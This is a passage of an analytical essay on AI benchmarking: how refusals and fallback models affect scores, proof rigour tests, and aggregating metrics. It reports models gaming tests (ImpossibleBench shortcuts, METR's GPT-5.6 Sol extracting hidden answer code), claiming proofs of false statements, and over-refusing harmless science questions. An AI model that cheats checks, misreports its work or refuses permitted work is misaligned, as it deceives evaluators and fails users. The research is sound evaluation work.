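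OpenAI found GPT-5 safer than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. GPT-5 was also substantially more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. The paper's controlled experiments gave similar results and are better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. Human and automated evaluators also consistently preferred safe completions, although people who like a polite partial answer may not notice what it leaves out.

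Safe completions also make refusals harder to count. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its human evaluators to label a response a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for. By that rule, the advice about the filing cabinet is a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores responses from 1, for a direct answer, to 5, for scolding the user, rejecting even safe related requests or ending the conversation. The filing cabinet advice would score 2, a partial refusal with a useful alternative. A developer that switches to safe completions could therefore report far fewer refusals while its users get little more of what they asked for.

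Partial answers also raise a problem of honesty, because a user who isn't told that something is missing may think the answer is complete. Outright refusal avoids this. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader move in research towards refusals that include an explanation and suggest safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the decision to refuse and tries to make the refusal more constructive.

### Scoring a refusal on a capability test

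Capability tests also contain questions that some models won't answer. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 tasks, refuses 10 and gets 72 of the other 90 right. The tester can count the refusals as failures, treat them as missing values, or give the refused tasks to a substitute model and count its answers. Here the substitute gets 6 of the 10 right.

| Treatment of the 10 refusals | Calculation | Score |
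|---|---|---|
| Failures | 72/100 | 72% |
| Missing values | 72/90 | 80% |
| Answers from a substitute | (72 + 6)/100 | 78% |

A rival that attempts everything and gets 76 right would win if refusals counted as failures and lose under the other two rules. In general, if a model refuses a share r of the tasks and gets a share a of the rest right, while the substitute gets a share s of the refused tasks right, the scores are:

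failures: a(1 − r)

missing values: a

substitute: a(1 − r) + sr

Counting refusals as failures shows what a user would get from this model alone on this mix of tasks. Leaving them out shows how well the model does the work it is permitted to do, but it measures capability on the whole test only if the refused tasks are about as hard for the model as the others. Without safeguards, the model in the example could have scored anywhere from 72% to 82%. If a second model answers the refused tasks, the score describes the whole product, including both models and the filter that chooses between them.

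These choices mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI development. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. Programmers using the API got a refusal unless they switched on this fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI published scores with and without the fallback. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 came second with 93.18% with the fallback, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

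If both scores come from the same set of answers, Opus 4.8 supplied nearly 38 of the 93 points. Leaving out the refused questions would then have given Fable 5 between 89% and 100%, depending on how many of them Opus 4.8 got right. So the low score is almost no guide to Fable 5's knowledge of science, and much of the high score comes from Opus 4.8's answers. Across all of Vals AI's benchmarks, though, the treatment of refusals hardly changed the overall score, which was 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it.

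Excluding refused tasks is fairer if they are excluded for every model, since they may be easier or harder than the rest. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without switching to another model. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. The evaluators had to search the logs to identify these tasks, because Fable 5's software did not mention a change of model in the answer.

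### Listings "with fallback"

Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5 with Anthropic's fallback to Opus 4.8 and included the fallback answers in the score. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and the combination ranked first with a score of 64.9. Anthropic had said that the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions. An index with many science questions will trigger the safeguards more often than most customers do.

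Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, over 7 points more than Opus 4.8 on its own, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions for it as a fallback. The fallback probably didn't decide the ranking. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on those questions as on the whole test, it contributed around 4 points. Counting them all as failures would then leave Fable 5 with about 49%, still ahead. Fable 5 would lose its lead under that scoring only if Opus 4.8 had answered nearly all of them correctly.

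A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback)" at 60 on a revised index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8. The label is accurate, but a reader who sees only the chart could easily mistake the score for a single model's. Anthropic had also withdrawn Fable 5 by then, so customers couldn't use the leading entry.

The method may not treat all developers alike. In its general methodology, Artificial Analysis says that if every available API for a proprietary model blocks a question, this may lower the model's score, though not by a material amount. A developer that offers a substitute model can recover some of those points, while one whose model just refuses can't. This is reasonable for someone buying the product, since a weaker answer is often better than none, but it makes the models themselves harder to compare because one model's score includes another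 model's answers.

Anthropic has handled safeguards differently across benchmarks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it gave Fable 5.1 zero on tasks where the safeguards intervened. On other benchmarks, it let an older model finish the work when that happened. On Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools, it ran Fable 5.1 with safeguards but ran the comparison models without them.

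Even the frequency of substitution depends on whether runs or turns are counted. In one set of long programming tasks, the substitute took at least one turn in 72% of the runs but fewer than 1% of all turns. Both figures are needed, because the 72% alone would make the result look like joint work, and the substitute could have handled a decisive step in its few turns.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

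In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) calls them the same model with different levels of safeguards. Their weights are identical, but Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block or divert risky work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these restrictions for people whose work requires it.

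Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are equally capable if capability is a property of the weights, but they score differently on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes computational biology among its command-line tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the safeguards are the obvious explanation. A study of what the weights make possible should use the higher figure, while someone deciding what to expect from the public product should use the lower one.

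Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are not equally useful to everyone. A novelist may never notice a difference, while a security engineer who has to test an attack on her own company's server may find Fable 5.1 useless for that. An engineer at a firm without approval gets no benefit from Mythos 5.1. Usefulness also changes when Anthropic adjusts the classifiers, even if the weights stay the same. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* makes the same point about test scores, which can go out of date without a new model.

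Whether Fable and Mythos are equally good depends partly on how they behave. When Anthropic released the earlier pair, it reasoned that Fable 5's alignment (how well its conduct matches what its developer intends) would be similar to Mythos 5's because they shared an underlying model. Its later tests of the 5.1 pair show a limit to this reasoning. With the safeguards on, Fable 5.1 sometimes handed a conversation to an older, slightly less well-behaved model, which made the whole system's conduct slightly worse on several measures. Mythos 5.1, tested without the cybersecurity classifiers, was slightly more likely to help with forbidden attacks. Anthropic adds that the older models were less able to give dangerous help.

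"Good" can also refer to the consequences of releasing a product. Mythos 5.1 may do more good than Fable 5.1 in a vaccine laboratory, but more harm if anyone could use it. Although the two have identical weights, which is better in this sense depends on who has access. The same is true when a developer holds back a whole model.

### A cost, or part of doing the work well

Developers have long worried that making a model safer would make it worse at other things. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic discussed this loss as an "alignment tax". For refusals, the tax is the useful work that a model's safeguards prevent. It is unusually easy to measure with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 because they have the same weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the loss was about 5 points out of 61.

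Many users think refusals make a model less useful. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* also lists frequent refusals of harmless science questions among customers' complaints about Fable 5. Sending a student's question about how cells divide to an older model leaves the student worse off without making anyone safer.

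Subtracting every refusal treats the fake bank email and the cell biology question alike. A model that helped fraudsters would lose no points on those requests, so it would score higher than one that refused them. The calculation leaves out the people whose passwords it helped to steal, because they aren't its users. Subtracting refusals as ordinary failures also overstates the harm some of them do, because a refusal, unlike a convincing wrong answer, misleads nobody.

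On the opposing view, knowing what not to do is part of being good at a job. A pharmacist who fills a forged prescription is worse at her job than one who turns it away, however quickly she works. AutomationBench-AA's rule about conditions that a model must not break is consistent with this view. The view fits safe completions particularly well, because deciding how much of a question to answer takes skill.

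But under this view someone has to decide which refusals are correct, and the developer usually does. Its rules may protect the public, or they may protect the company from lawsuits and embarrassment, and a benchmark that rewarded obedience to them would give credit in both cases. Giving credit for refusals on a capability test would also hide what the model can do. A model with dangerous knowledge of biology could get the same score as a model with none, and safety researchers especially need to tell the two apart.

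The comparison with a pharmacist also suits some refusals better than others. A model that reads a request, sees the likely harm and offers a safer alternative has shown something like judgement. When a classifier stops the conversation, the model hasn't judged anything, and the classifier is more like a locked cabinet in the pharmacy, which may be a sensible precaution but doesn't make the pharmacist better at her job. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers block some harmless work because it chose a wide margin of safety. "Tax" seems the right word for those blocks, even if the added safety justifies them.

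A developer can also lower the tax by making its safeguards more precise. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the next pair, released on 9 November, which is again one model under two sets of safeguards. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026) and that the safeguards are as robust as before (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*). These are the company's own claims, and a percentage reduction doesn't show how many legitimate requests the classifiers still block. If both claims are true, this is progress on either view of refusals, but a test that ran the model without its safeguards would not detect it.

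## Rigour in the work itself

A model can reach the right result by steps that don't support it. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s. He gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3.

Rigour is the soundness of the steps that lead to a result. The pupil's answer of 1/4 is accurate, but his method isn't rigorous. He is still honest, because he believes the method works. A better test might reveal his mistake, but it wouldn't make his working any sounder. An attempt can also be rigorous without reaching a result, as when a mathematician soundly proves half of a theorem and states where her proof stops.

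Someone who only wants the value of 16/64 may not care how a pupil found it. In research, nobody knows the answer in advance, so the steps that led to a result are the main reason to believe it.

### Grading the proof instead of the answer

On the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, every answer is a whole number and only the answers are marked. The best contestants go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems and requires full proofs. By early 2025, leading models matched top human contestants on tests like the AIME. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on the Olympiad.

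Eleven reasoning models attempted each of the 2025 olympiad problems four times and were asked for detailed proofs. The four judges had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two judges independently graded each proof out of seven points, with partial credit for real progress. The maximum total was 42. For most models, the judges didn't know which model had written a proof, but five models were added later and were not fully anonymous.

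The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2 points or fewer, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks.

Flawed logic was the most common fault. OpenAI's o3-mini often called a crucial step "trivial" instead of proving it. Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held in general. This works well in a contest that asks only for a number, but it doesn't prove the pattern. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but when n is 40 it equals 41 × 41. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied a problem's condition, then gave "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single final answer.

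The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't. The exceptions were two attempts in which o3 admitted it couldn't produce a rigorous solution.

### The rise in proof scores

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and two of its developers described this to Scientific American as a step towards solving hallucination.

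GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics. The same paper reports that the best model released before the 2025 contest scored just below 5% on it. *Proof or Bluff?* gives a higher starting point of about 25%, because it counts Gemini 2.5 Pro as available before the problems became public. The improvement is large from either starting point, though the two years had different problems and grading.

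For the 2026 contest, three models graded the proofs first and people then reviewed every grade. Some AI graders had been very inaccurate a year earlier, when o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points and the human judges gave them 0.9. By 2026, GPT-5.4's grades were almost identical to the final human ones, though this may be partly because the reviewers started from the automated grades. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still graded too generously. It gave its own proofs 85.7%, compared with a final grade of 74.4%, and those of Claude Opus 4.6 66.1%, compared with 47.0%, so it seems to have been lenient in general, not just towards itself.

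Research problems are a harder test. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams attempted them. About 30 specialists refereed the solutions, and at least two graded each one without knowing which system had written it.

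For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best single system got six or seven basically right. On one geometry problem, no system made substantial progress. These figures aren't a success rate for research in general. The organisers dropped two candidate problems that could be settled quickly from existing papers, which made the set harder, but they also required short proofs, which many research results don't have.

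The referees repeatedly found that the systems worked out routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. This made the proofs slow to check, because the detail was where the reader least needed it. Sometimes a solution justified a key point by appealing to "standard arguments", or by citing a paper that didn't contain the result. o3-mini similarly called crucial steps trivial, but on far easier mathematics.

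### Asking for a proof of something false

A false statement has no sound proof, so a model that claims to have proved one must have made an error. A tester can therefore detect a lack of rigour without finding the faulty step.

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used a model to alter problems from 2025 contests so that the statement to be proved was plausible but false. One original problem was to prove that a polynomial has at least one non-real root, and the altered version was to prove that all its roots are real. After an olympiad medallist reviewed the changes, 504 problems remained. Of the ten models tested, GPT-5 did best, but it "proved" the false statement 29% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time.

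Models that solved more of the original problems generally accepted fewer of the false versions, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was an exception, despite having the third-best score on the originals. Among the problems that required a proof, GPT-5 claimed to prove the false version of 47.7% of those it couldn't solve in their original form, and even of 21.5% of those it could.

MathArena includes a similar test, BrokenArXiv, which uses false versions of statements from recent research papers. A model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't provide a proof, so it doesn't have to understand the research. The table compares the results with scores on the 2026 olympiad, and both sets of figures come from *Beyond Benchmarks*.

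| Model | Olympiad proofs | False statements the model did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

These four models rank in the same order on both tests, but the gaps between them are very different. GPT-5.5 was only 3 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on the olympiad, where there was little room left to improve, but 34 points ahead on the false statements. A mathematician who isn't sure whether a conjecture is true would notice the second difference far more than the first.

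A low score on BrokenArXiv may not be entirely due to poor reasoning. The prompt asks for a proof, and a model may comply with a request it would have questioned in another setting, though the user still receives an unsound proof.

### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write proofs that a computer can check. The checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", and Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete. When OpenAI published ten AI-generated results with Lean proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no such gaps.

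Lean's check of a proof is a much stronger guarantee than a referee's approval, because a referee may get tired or accept a step that merely looks standard. But the check applies only to the statement as someone has written it in Lean, which may not be the statement they meant to prove.

Twin primes, for example, are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians suspect that there are infinitely many, meaning that for every number n there is a prime p, larger than n, such that p + 2 is also prime. If the translator leaves out "larger than n", the pair 3 and 5 proves the statement for every n. Lean would rightly accept this proof because every step is sound, but the proof doesn't show that there are infinitely many twin primes.

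People therefore still have to read the formal statement and the definitions it relies on. On a public leaderboard run by Lean, software verifies the solutions and people carefully review new problems. Reading a statement is usually much quicker than checking a proof, though research statements can depend on long chains of definitions. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is important or whether its author credits earlier work.

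Even when a proof has been checked, its announcement may describe it inaccurately. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for the motion of fluids. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that when the company published the argument with a Lean version, the written claim was narrower than the announcement.

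Formal proofs are also hard to write. On MathArena's set of 41 research statements, GPT-5.5 produced a valid Lean proof for 17%, although it correctly answered 74% of a separate set of research questions that have a definite final answer. A single problem can require thousands of lines of Lean, so the lower score isn't evidence that the model's ordinary proofs are wrong.

### The 722 manuscripts

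On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that some of the results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

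OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One had a wrong plus or minus sign, which invalidated a central argument there and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts. Lean catches mistakes like a wrong sign in the middle of an argument, because the faulty step doesn't follow from the one before it.

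Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this is not an error rate, because many of the results still lack independent verification. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, considered seven relevant, and found only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae still gave the number of withdrawals as three at the end of November, which is mildly reassuring but may also reflect how slowly mathematicians can review hundreds of papers.

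The model's success rate is also hard to work out. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but one group of results may cover several problems, and OpenAI left out results it considered minor. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve. This would help readers decide how far to trust the proofs that nobody has formalised, because a proof deserves more suspicion if the model that produced it usually fails.

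Some manuscripts are very difficult to read. Mathematician Melissa Lee writes in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. An unreadable proof may still be sound, but without a Lean version, mathematicians can only check it by reading it, so an argument that experts can't follow gives them little reason to believe the result. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

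### Work that only satisfies the scorer

Outside mathematics, automatic scorers are rarely as strict as Lean. Software tests, for example, only check how a program behaves in particular cases, so a model can sometimes pass them without solving the problem.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models take shortcuts to pass tests. They changed the tests in programming tasks so that no program could both pass them and match the written description. They told the models to follow the description, so any model that passed had taken a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects and 54% in another, but only 2.9% in a set of short, self-contained problems. More capable models tended to take more shortcuts, although newer Claude models took fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

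Instructions made a large difference to how often GPT-5 took shortcuts. On short problems with contradictory tests, the strictest wording reduced the rate from 92% to 1%. On the realistic software tasks, giving the model the option to stop and ask for a person reduced it from 54% to 9%. The wording didn't significantly affect scores on the original short problems, so the model didn't need shortcuts to do well on them. These results are for models from 2025, and the rates may be very different for current ones.

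Shortcuts also raise a model's score on a benchmark with faulty tests, because a model that does whatever the tests require scores higher than one that follows the task description.

### Three time horizons for one model

The same behaviour prevented METR (2026) from getting a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the estimate depended mostly on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

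| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the first figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's. The last is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

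However they are counted, these runs don't show how the model would have done if it had attempted the tasks properly, and the same is true of refusals on a capability test.

For usable work, 11.3 hours is the best of the three figures, because a run that copied the expected answer is useless to someone who needs a working program. The figure may still be too high, because METR counts undetected cheating as success. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, automated monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the shortcuts on realistic software tasks. Even when a run passes without cheating, a maintainer might reject the code.

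None of the three is a good measure of capability. The 11.3-hour figure is probably too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. The figure of over 270 hours measures the ability to pass by any means, which may matter to a security team but is different from the ability to write software.

Discarding the runs with cheating probably overestimates the model's capability, because it assumes that the model would have succeeded on them as often as on the others, and a model has more reason to cheat when honest work is failing. Zhong and colleagues found that letting models try again after a failed test raised the average rate of shortcuts from 33% to 38%. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The model's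 capability is therefore probably between 11.3 and 71 hours, though the intervals are too wide for much confidence. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

A better estimate would require new runs. METR could close the loopholes and repeat the tasks on which the model cheated, or it could tell the model to stop and report when it can't finish by permitted means. The second approach would take less work, but its effectiveness depends on the model. Giving the model an option to stop worked very well on GPT-5 but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

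## One measure, several measures, and what counts as an improvement

METR could publish three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a company usually has to choose one model, even if the most capable is also the least honest. Suppose it has scored three hypothetical models from 0 to 1 on each of capability, usefulness, honesty and rigour.

| Model | Capability | Usefulness | Honesty | Rigour | Average | Geometric mean |
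|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.650 | 0.624 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.643 | 0.641 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.630 | 0.629 |

A has the highest average. B has the highest geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. If the company rejects any model with an honesty score below 0.65, only C remains. No model is a Pareto improvement on another (better on at least one quality and worse on none), because the more capable of any two models in this table is also the less honest.

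### What each rule assumes

Averaging lets a gain on one scale make up for an equal loss on any other. The company therefore has to believe that a tenth of a point of honesty is worth a tenth of a point of capability, whatever the model's current scores. Nothing about the scores guarantees this. If the tester had stretched the honesty scale by a fifth, so that A scored 0.48, B 0.72 and C 0.84, B would have the highest average.

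Stretching a scale doesn't change how models rank by geometric mean, because it raises every model's result by the same proportion. This rule treats equal percentage gains as equal, so raising A's honesty from 0.40 to 0.44 helps as much as raising its capability from 0.90 to 0.99. It also gives a mean of zero to a model that scores zero on any quality. That only makes sense if zero means none of the quality. If the honesty scale ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, A would have the highest geometric mean.

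Setting a floor for honesty requires only that the company can rank models by honesty and choose a cutoff. A fails however capable it is, but the result for B depends on the cutoff. With a floor of 0.60, B would also pass, and it beats C on both kinds of mean. If the honesty test has a margin of error of 0.05, B may have failed the stricter floor only because of measurement error. The company also needs a second rule to choose among the models that pass.

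The Pareto comparison assumes the least, since it requires only an order on each scale and doesn't weigh one quality against another. A new version of B with an honesty score of 0.70 and no other change would be a Pareto improvement on both B and C. But each added measure makes such clear cases rarer. If a coin toss decided which of two models was better on each measure, one model would win on all four measures in one case out of eight. With nine measures, one model would win on all of them in only one case out of 256. Real scores tend to rise together, so clear wins are more common than that, but many comparisons between leading models will have no winner.

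### The case for one number

A company choosing between AI systems has to rank them overall, which means weighing honesty against capability. Other people can criticise a formula more easily than a hunch. This is a good reason for each buyer to have a formula, but it doesn't show that all buyers should use the same one.

One number per model also gives one curve over time, which people can read easily and forecasters can extend. An average of several benchmarks suits this better than a single benchmark, because models eventually reach full marks on any one benchmark and averaging removes some of the noise. Averaging also loses little information when scores rise together, as the strong common factor in benchmark scores suggests they do. But those benchmarks test capability, and the other qualities don't always rise with it. If a developer released model C, then B, then A, the average would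 rise each time while honesty fell from 0.70 to 0.40.

The remaining argument for a single total is that it keeps developers accountable. A developer with nine separate results can advertise only the ones that went up, but it can't do that with a total calculated by an outsider. However, requiring every developer to publish a fixed list of results in full would also prevent selective reporting, and it would show the fall in honesty.

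### The case for several

A single total doesn't show how a model's results vary by category. Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Raschka (2026) calculated its category results as 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge and reasoning, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total but suit very different buyers. On version 4.3, two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 53 points, but Astra scored about 7 points higher on command-line work, and Fable 5.1 was better at simulated office projects and scientific programming. Fable 5.1 also cost $7.63 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra.

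Every summary leaves out information, but this matters only if the missing information would change a decision. It would probably change the decision of a buyer who needs command-line work on a budget.

People also disagree about the weights, and no experiment can show whether honesty, for example, should count for 25% or 35%. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a proposal for ranking models by users' preferences, repeats the objection that a plain average treats all the measures as the same kind of thing. In the invented example, A wins if honesty's weight is below about 28%, B wins between 28% and 33%, and C wins above that, assuming the other three qualities share the remaining weight equally.

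Reporting the four scores separately leaves this problem to readers, who may weigh the scores carelessly or look only at the first column. A better compromise is to report the range of weights over which each model wins. Here, the ranges show that A's lead is fragile, which readers couldn't tell from its average of 0.650.

The argument about gaming is less convincing. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares a benchmark to an election in which the tests are the voters, and treats deliberately training on the test data as manipulating the result. For benchmarks that combine rankings, it assumes that moving up on one test never lowers a model's overall position. Under that assumption, training on one test's data can't lower the model's overall position if it improves the result on that test and leaves the others unchanged. Developers can also use a published formula to see where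 extra points are easiest to gain.

But a total score also dilutes the effect of gaming. A 20-point gain on a test with a weight of 5% adds only one point to the total, though it would look impressive if reported alone. Separate scores don't make gaming harder, but they make it easier to notice when one result rises much more than related ones.

### Arrow's theorem

To try to avoid the problem of comparing scales, the company could average the models' ranks, which use only their order on each quality. But the comparison between A and B would then depend on whether C is on the list. B comes first when C is included, but if the company drops C, A and B tie with two first places each.

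In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to benchmarks, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models, no method can always produce a consistent overall ranking and also meet all of these conditions:

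- No single task decides every comparison.
- If every task ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

Many benchmarks rank models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins across all tasks. Zhang and Hardt show that this breaks the third condition, using an example in which a fourth model, W, joins three models compared on nine tasks.

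| Number of tasks | Order before W | Order with W |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

At first X and Y tie with 10 wins each, and Z has 7. When W is added, Y beats it on all nine tasks and X beats it on only six, so Y leads X by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of X, Y and Z on each task hasn't changed. (The paper gives X 17 wins, but this error doesn't affect the overall ranking.)

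Majority voting avoids this by deciding each pair separately, but in this example it produces no ranking, because X beats Y on six tasks, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for both problems in HELM, a Stanford University benchmark that reports several measures besides accuracy. They used its results on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, and treated each measure as a vote. In 51 subjects they found a cycle of three models in which each beat the next and the last beat the first. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

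But GPT-3.5's answers averaged 1.00 bytes and GPT-4's averaged 1.17, a difference no user would notice. Giving length the same weight as accuracy creates the circle, so the example is partly a warning against choosing measures badly.

Gordienko and colleagues also ranked models by their average position on accuracy, speed and length. In 44 subjects, they found cases where adding one more model reversed the order of two others. In world history, adding Llama-2, the least accurate of the 16 models, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

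The theorem requires a method that works for every possible combination of rankings, but real measures don't disagree in every possible way. Suppose the models can be arranged in a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues call such rankings single-peaked, and majority voting on them can't produce a cycle. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. The invented models also meet this condition, with B in the middle, although A ties with both of the others.

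Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because averages use the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. But anyone who averages scores has to assume that the gaps on different tests are comparable. If they aren't, a test with widely spread scores can determine the result almost by itself. Zhang and Hardt add that developers gain more from improving on the tests where progress is easy.

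### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how unstable existing benchmarks are. They call a benchmark diverse if its tasks rank the models differently, and sensitive if changes that should not matter can alter the overall ranking.

Researchers took seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks and simulated replacing some of each task's correct answers with random ones. This keeps the models in the same order on the task but brings their scores closer together, so the task counts for less in the average. They then searched for the combination of changes that disturbed the overall ranking most. On OpenLLM, which has a diversity of 0.82 out of 1, these changes reversed the order of 54% of all pairs of models. On SuperGLUE, which has a diversity of 0.13, they reversed 12%. Across the benchmarks, diversity and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96, though two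 artificial benchmarks at the extremes may have strengthened it.

For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and added lower-ranked ones chosen to cause the most disruption. The correlation with diversity was weaker, at 0.61. Still, on more than half of the benchmarks, one or more leading models moved at least half the maximum possible distance.

These are worst cases, because the search could leave as little as 1% of a task's answers intact, which almost removes the task from the average. When it had to leave at least half intact, the share of reversed pairs on OpenLLM fell from 54% to 13%. A developer or journalist who changed the weights modestly would usually disrupt the rankings less.

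The choice of weights in an index can change how it ranks models only when its tasks rank them differently. An index that covers honesty as well as capability will therefore tend to be less stable than one that covers capability alone, and a very stable index may just be measuring the same thing many times.

### Whose weights

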